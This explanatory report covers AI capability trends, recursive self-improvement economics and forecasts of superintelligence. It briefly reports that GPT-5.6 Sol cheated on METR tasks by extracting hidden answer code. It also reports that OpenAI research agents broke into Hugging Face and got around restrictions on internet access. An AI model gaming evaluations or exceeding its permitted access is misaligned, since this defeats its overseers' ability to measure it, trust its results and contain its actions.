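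METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and remeasured 14 of the models. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on the choice of a few particular tasks.

The longest horizons are much less certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn. Finding the point where a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and the best models failed too few. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. In January, she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was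 much too low.

Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Even a reliable time horizon is a poor guide to how well a model would do most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers, whereas someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. METR expects a model's time horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

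### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's main measure of progress looks much less dramatic. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. But if some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how the two tests compare, and so put models that took only one of them on the same scale. The index assumes that model $m$'s score on benchmark $j$ follows

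$$s_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (C_m - D_j)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_j$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, then rescales $C_m$ to get the index. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so a model with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

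GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone. In software engineering, it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which is linear growth. Kelly could fairly say that companies need ten times as much effective compute each year just to add another 14 points.

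But the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential probably describe the same progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to what METR found. Elo ratings in chess also show exponential improvement as a straight line.

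Kelly's claim is therefore true on the ECI but false on time horizons, which are easier to interpret for someone deciding how much work to give an AI. The return on inputs doesn't look modest on that measure, because the length of task that AI can do grew roughly sevenfold as effective compute grew tenfold.

Kelly also treats better algorithms as a mere input, but AI researchers have to discover them. These algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year. If AI can do the research behind them, it could set off the loop of self-improvement that Good imagined.

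### When would self-improvement accelerate?

Such a loop won't necessarily speed up. Economists analyse it with simple models of research, several of which Cunningham and colleagues work through in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that METR presented in July 2026. In a common version, software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b} R^{k}$$

- $A$ is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed set of computers.
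- $R$ is research effort.
- $b$ describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- $k$ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The returns to research are $r = k/b$. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling of total research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency.

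Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting $A$ for $R$ and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, apart from a constant:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{k-b} = A^{b(r-1)}$$

If $r$ is above 1, this rate rises as $A$ grows, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows. Each doubling takes $2^{b(1-r)}$ times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if $b = 1$ and the first takes a year.

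| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| *All five* | *95* | *60* | *46* |

Each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before at $r = 0.7$, but only 0.87 times as long at $r = 1.2$. In the second case, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve well before then, though nobody knows when.

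The table also shows that the change at $r = 1$ is less abrupt than people often suggest. Software would become eight times as efficient in under four years at $r = 0.7$, and in about two and a half years at $r = 1.2$. The difference between the two cases is enormous after ten years, but much smaller in the first two or three.

Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central guess of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That range includes both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown. Researchers would need good records of the effort that went into past improvements to narrow it, and AI companies publish very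 little about this. $r$ could also fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

### Could a shortage of computers block the loop?

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but a company that suddenly had a million digital researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments.

To see how much this could matter, split research effort into thinking, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$:

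$$R = L^{a}\, C^{1-a}$$

If AI does the thinking and the company buys no more chips, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$ while $C$ stays fixed. Research effort then grows only as fast as $A^{a}$, and progress accelerates only if $a \times r$ is above 1. Suppose $r$ is 1.2 and thinking and computing matter equally, so $a$ is 0.5. The product is then 0.6, so progress slows down, although it would have accelerated with unlimited computers.

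This formula allows some substitution between thinking and experiments. If researchers could replace experiments with thought more easily, the shortage would matter less. They might do this by choosing experiments better, stopping failed ones early, or learning from small models what they would otherwise test on large ones. If they couldn't substitute at all, extra thinking would soon stop helping.

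*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how well computing power and human researchers can substitute for each other. In the basic version of the estimate, they are good substitutes, so a self-improvement loop could continue without more chips. A second version accounts for realistic experiments getting larger as the most advanced models grow. In that version, they are poor substitutes, and a shortage of computing power would hold back even a huge number of digital researchers.

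The disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. With a fixed number of chips, a company can train many small models or one enormous one. If a trick that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. But if many tricks fail at full size, researchers have to run full-size tests, which need far more chips.

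Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, thinks AI can speed up some parts of AI research more easily than others. Agents can cheaply try thousands of ways to prompt a model or improve the harness around it. Pretraining is harder to improve this way because testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of time and money. AI might therefore find the easy improvements very quickly and leave the hard ones for people. Cunningham says that research by agents would sustain itself only if each generation of agents, without human input, improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it.

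### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During an 11-week investigation, METR's researchers saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

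The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models.

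METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

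Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, and it also benefits when an outside group reports that its research has doubled in speed.

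Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. It had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

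Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it only 2.2 times as fast, unless AI also took over some of the remaining 45%.

Anthropic says that AI is speeding up AI development. By Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that can design its own successor.

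A twofold speed-up doesn't by itself show that $r$ is above 1. A single improvement in tools might make a company's researchers permanently twice as fast, but in an accelerating loop the speed-up has to keep growing. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are consistent with the early stage of such a loop, but they come from overlapping data, and the margin of error on the last one includes all three. Another year of measurements would be much better evidence than any of the estimates so far.

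### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. *Research acceleration*, a November update from the company, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, and the figures show how much human direction matters.

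| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

All these figures are OpenAI's own. The agents' success rate also varies by task, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

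OpenAI's researchers still find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. When asked separately about giving up staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. Because they would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power, computing power may already be the scarcer resource, as people who expect a compute bottleneck would predict.

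A large increase in agent labour hasn't obviously produced a similar jump in AI progress. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the daily amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, from the equivalent of half a working day to 5.7 working days. On OpenAI's version of the ECI, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch's figure of 14. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, and research can take months to show up in a finished model. But if the extra agent labour had multiplied useful research effort by anything close to 11, a bigger difference should eventually appear.

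The report also suggests why the effect might be small. OpenAI's staff said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent. One of them thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

METR has tested this kind of judgment directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, includes results on much longer and more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical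 arguments. An AI researcher that can write any program but can't tell which experiment is worth running will still need a person to direct its work.

### Do the charts overstate real work?

Naam thinks METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real research. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths he predicts from the models' ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. People who know a project well might do METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR times, but he says this can't explain the whole gap.

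A constant gap wouldn't matter much in the long run. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's figures suggest that he is right about the 80% horizon but that the 50% horizon has grown quickly. We can fit METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

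| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at ambitious tasks but kept failing at some short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If those tasks became harder, both horizons understate the progress.

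The two horizons matter for different kinds of self-improvement. A researcher who can check results quickly might use an agent that fails half the time, running it several times and keeping the best attempt. That could be enough to double the pace of research. To automate research fully, companies would need agents that fail much less often or reliably notice when they have failed, and the evidence of progress toward such agents is much weaker.

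### Money, chips and power

Even if AI can't speed itself up, its inputs can keep growing for a while. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, data or computing power would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

The trends can't all continue at their present rates for much longer than that. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that spends $100 billion on computing this year would have to spend almost $10 trillion a year five years from now, about a twelfth of what the world now produces annually.

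Electricity sets a similar limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If chips do 1.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity each year, the power needed grows about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a company that needs one gigawatt today would need about 135 gigawatts in five years, more than a quarter of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Unless efficiency improves much faster, the growth in computing will slow before the end of 2031.

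Progress would slow in that case, but it needn't stop. If spending stayed flat, cheaper computing and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year. If each tenfold increase still added 14 points to the ECI, the index would rise by about nine points a year instead of 14, and time horizons would double every six or seven months instead of every four. These estimates may be too optimistic, because researchers might find better algorithms more slowly with less computing power for experiments.

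A software loop with $r$ above 1 could avoid these limits for some time, since better software needs no new power stations. The returns to research and the need for experiments therefore matter a great deal. If the loop is weak, money and electricity will probably determine the pace of progress by the early 2030s.

### Have the companies slowed down?

People could also choose to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

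OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after its research agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, it announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

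These pauses don't seem to have lasted long or covered everything. By November, OpenAI's staff were describing how they developed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October, around the time of Amodei's appeal or soon after. None of the companies has committed to a limit on how fast its models may improve.

A company's safety rules could require it to act if AI sped up its research enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands under its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

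## When do forecasters expect each, and how far apart?

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, a well-known group of forecasters predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. A large survey of AI researchers puts human-level AI in the 2040s. Forecasters disagree partly about the evidence, but they also mean very different things by human-level AI. Few give separate estimates of when it will arrive and how long superintelligence would take after that.

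### Dates for human-level AI

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that these researchers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts calls this level of ability high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In its survey a year earlier, 738 researchers had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

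A machine that outperforms people at *every* task is well past AGI, so anyone who took the question literally should expect AGI before HLMI. Müller and Bostrom had used "HLMI" for something easier, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013, their 170 respondents gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

Several other forecasts are earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, used to expect AGI in about 50 years but by 2025 expected it in about five, even on questions that require the AI to have some skill at robotics. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, ran a public survey about AI progress in 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030.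 People choose whether to take part in surveys like this, and those who expect AGI soon may be more likely to.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | 50% date |
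|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task better than people | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 | every cognitive task better than people | 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

Forecast dates depend on who answers and when, as well as on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project's participants expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task four years before Alexander expects it to manage 90% of knowledge work, which is an easier standard.

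*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts an easier milestone than any of these, using tasks from actual work. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. The forecast excludes work that isn't text-based and counts work of "minimally sufficient quality" as success.

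Mertens and colleagues also found that AI has improved gradually across many tasks at once, rather than suddenly mastering a few. If that continues, there will be no obvious point at which AI becomes human-level, and a small change in the required quality could move the date by years.

### How the wording moves the answer

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to machines that could fully automate every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every occupation.

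Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, whether or not anyone automates them. A more likely explanation is that "every task" makes people think about what computers can do, while "every occupation" makes them picture a nurse or a judge and look for reasons a machine couldn't replace one. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the same definition, asking differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

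The Forecasting Research Institute described a scenario of "rapid" AI progress to LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, and asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario came closest to reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment below *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

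The same answer can come from people with very different expectations. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it, and thinks 6% would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower. Her answer should be

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.06 \approx 0.23$$

A colleague should give almost the same answer if they give rapid progress only a 5% chance but think a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower.

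### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents how likely it was, assuming HLMI existed, that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The overall median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, but there were large differences between the survey's four groups.

| Group | 50% date for HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
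|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on general AI | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 2050 | 5% | 50% |

The people at the conferences on general AI expected HLMI only ten years earlier than the most cited researchers, but they thought a gap of two years or less was three times as likely. They were by far the largest group, with 72 responses compared with 29 from the most cited researchers, so their answers strongly influenced the overall figure of 75%. The answers are more than 13 years old and were given long before today's AI models existed.

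In newer estimates, Alexander thinks there is a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and superhuman AI will be less than a year, a 50% chance that it will be less than four years and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten. He defines superhuman AI as obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different AIs could do this in different fields. His median gap rises from four years to ten if "superintelligence" instead means an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year, given control of laboratories and factories.

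The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. The superforecasters therefore seem to think that such AI would speed up progress a lot, but that this much acceleration would still be unlikely.

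### The AI Futures Project's stages

The AI Futures Project divides the route to superintelligence into stages:

- *Automated coder.* The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- *Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).* An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).* AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.
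- *Superintelligence.* AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AGI isn't one of the stages, but it would have to arrive before TED-AI or at the same time, because TED-AI is far beyond a typical adult. An automated coder might not count as AGI, since it could be bad at everything except programming.

The AI Futures Project introduced a new forecasting model in December 2025. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki 一色, 2026) gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a gap of just over three years. According to *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

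In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the group's forecasts had hardly changed. METR's report then suggested that AI was already speeding up research a lot. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

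All the contributors now expect an SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They estimated the SAR date in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in reported gains in researchers' productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
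| Extend the trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If those sources overstate how much AI is speeding up research, nearly all the dates are too early.

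The February date is also weak because fewer than 4% of the model's runs matched what happened in November. The model may well be wrong, and the runs that did match may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistakes but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but may have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than a possibility. He would still be surprised if companies had nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 without having done anything to slow down. Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and rejects the forecasts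 of imminent superintelligence based on them.

### The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031

We can estimate the chance of near-term superintelligence by multiplying the chance that human-level AI comes early enough by the chance that the gap is short enough. Human-level AI by the end of 2029 and a gap of no more than two years would be enough:

$$P(\text{ASI by 2031}) \geq P(\text{human-level by 2029}) \times P(\text{gap} \leq 2 \text{ years})$$

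The right-hand side is a minimum because other combinations would also work, such as human-level AI in 2027 and a gap of four years. The formula also assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

The slow estimate combines AI Impacts' dates with Müller and Bostrom's gap. The AI Impacts respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises two percentage points a year and reaches 14% in 2029. The fast estimate uses Alexander's figures, which, interpolated the same way, give a 32% chance by 2029 and a 33% chance of a gap of two years or less.

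| | Surveyed researchers | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of 2029 | 14% | 32% |
| Gap of two years or less | 10% | 33% |
| Both | 1.4% | 11% |

Including the other combinations raises the totals to roughly 2% and 17%. The slow figure is probably still a little high for these researchers, because the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 includes 2024 to 2026, which have almost passed.

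Alexander and the researchers disagree more about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI than about when human-level AI will arrive. His probability of early human-level AI is 2.3 times theirs, while his probability of a short gap is 3.3 times theirs. Combining their estimate for the date with his for the gap gives a 4.7% chance of both an early arrival and a short gap, compared with 3.2% using his estimate for the date and theirs for the gap.

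Definitions account for some of this. With Alexander's more demanding definition of superintelligence, his chance of a gap of two years or less falls to 25% and his result to 8%, so the date and the gap matter about equally. But that 25% is still two and a half times the survey's figure.

The AI Futures Project is much more confident than Alexander. The chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 is the chance of human-level AI by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does arrive, AI that outperforms the top experts will too. Anyone who puts the product at 35% or more must therefore put both chances at 35% or more. Alexander gives 25% for AGI by 2027 and 25% for a gap of less than a year, which multiply to about 6%. However, he wrote before METR's November report and said he mostly agreed with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Lifland's median date for an SAR has since moved from about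 2030 to 2027, so Alexander's estimates may have changed too.

Most of these forecasts also assume that nothing stops AI research. The surveys told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who accepts a 40% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 without a slowdown, but thinks there is a one in four chance that governments or companies will delay it past then, should lower their estimate to 30%.

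### Claims about the singularity

In August 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said AI may already have reached the singularity, the point after which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. Their claim, reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, goes further than any of the forecasts above. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems.

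Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, replied that the hacks showed bad security. He said OpenAI hadn't properly isolated the AI from the internet, which other organisations do routinely. He also said the attack was tedious, unsophisticated automation. He accepts that AI is slowly starting to drive its own improvement, but points out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Gary Marcus called the claim "laughable" because the singularity is supposed to come after AGI.

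The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that exponential growth looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on the curve, so feeling that we live at a turning point isn't evidence that we do. He is right about exponential growth, but in an accelerating loop of self-improvement, each doubling would take less time than the last, and researchers could measure that.

Predictability is also a poor test of superintelligence. People might fail to predict progress because AI had surpassed them or because companies kept their results secret. The hacks and proofs also come from only a few domains, which isn't enough for superintelligence.

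Several warnings in November were more specific. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), published by the defence news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she meant that this follows from extending a trend, not that it was her own best estimate.

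The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself. He saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the idea that a government could fall so soon an outlier. It says even most people who worry about such disasters think they are more likely a few years away than a few months.

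Some of these speakers have a stake in what people believe. Musk and Altman run companies that sell AI, and Crowcroft accuses Musk of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Christiano's warning is harder to explain as marketing, since he wants AI companies to pause, which would presumably cost OpenAI money. But he and Cotra are married, so they aren't independent voices. Cotra also works for METR, which wrote the report behind much of the alarm and depends on Anthropic for access to its models and staff. Sceptics have interests too. Marcus stands to gain money if AI falls short, and he has a long public record to defend.

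People inside the AI companies may also know more than outsiders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews don't show whether company researchers are right because they see unreleased models, or overconfident because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies.

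### How good have past forecasts been?

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online collection, lists several examples.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years |
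| I. J. Good | 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | a machine would have average human intelligence within 3 to 8 years |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010 |

Computers took 39 years to beat the world chess champion, not the predicted ten. But a list of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out everyone who was right. Not every early researcher was so optimistic, either. In 1973, Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Most of those whose answers Müller and Bostrom reproduce thought adult human-level intelligence was at least 50 years away.

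Müller and Bostrom mention the common observation that people tend to predict human-level AI in about 25 years, no matter when they are asked. Their respondents put it 27 or 28 years ahead, and a decade later AI Impacts' respondents put it 24 years ahead. The Metaculus forecasts broke this pattern by falling from about 50 years ahead to about five, a much larger drop than the time that had passed.

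Other forecasts have been too slow. Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In November, the group itself was surprised by a speed-up it had considered very unlikely. If METR's estimate is right, that was a bigger underestimate than the one about revenue.

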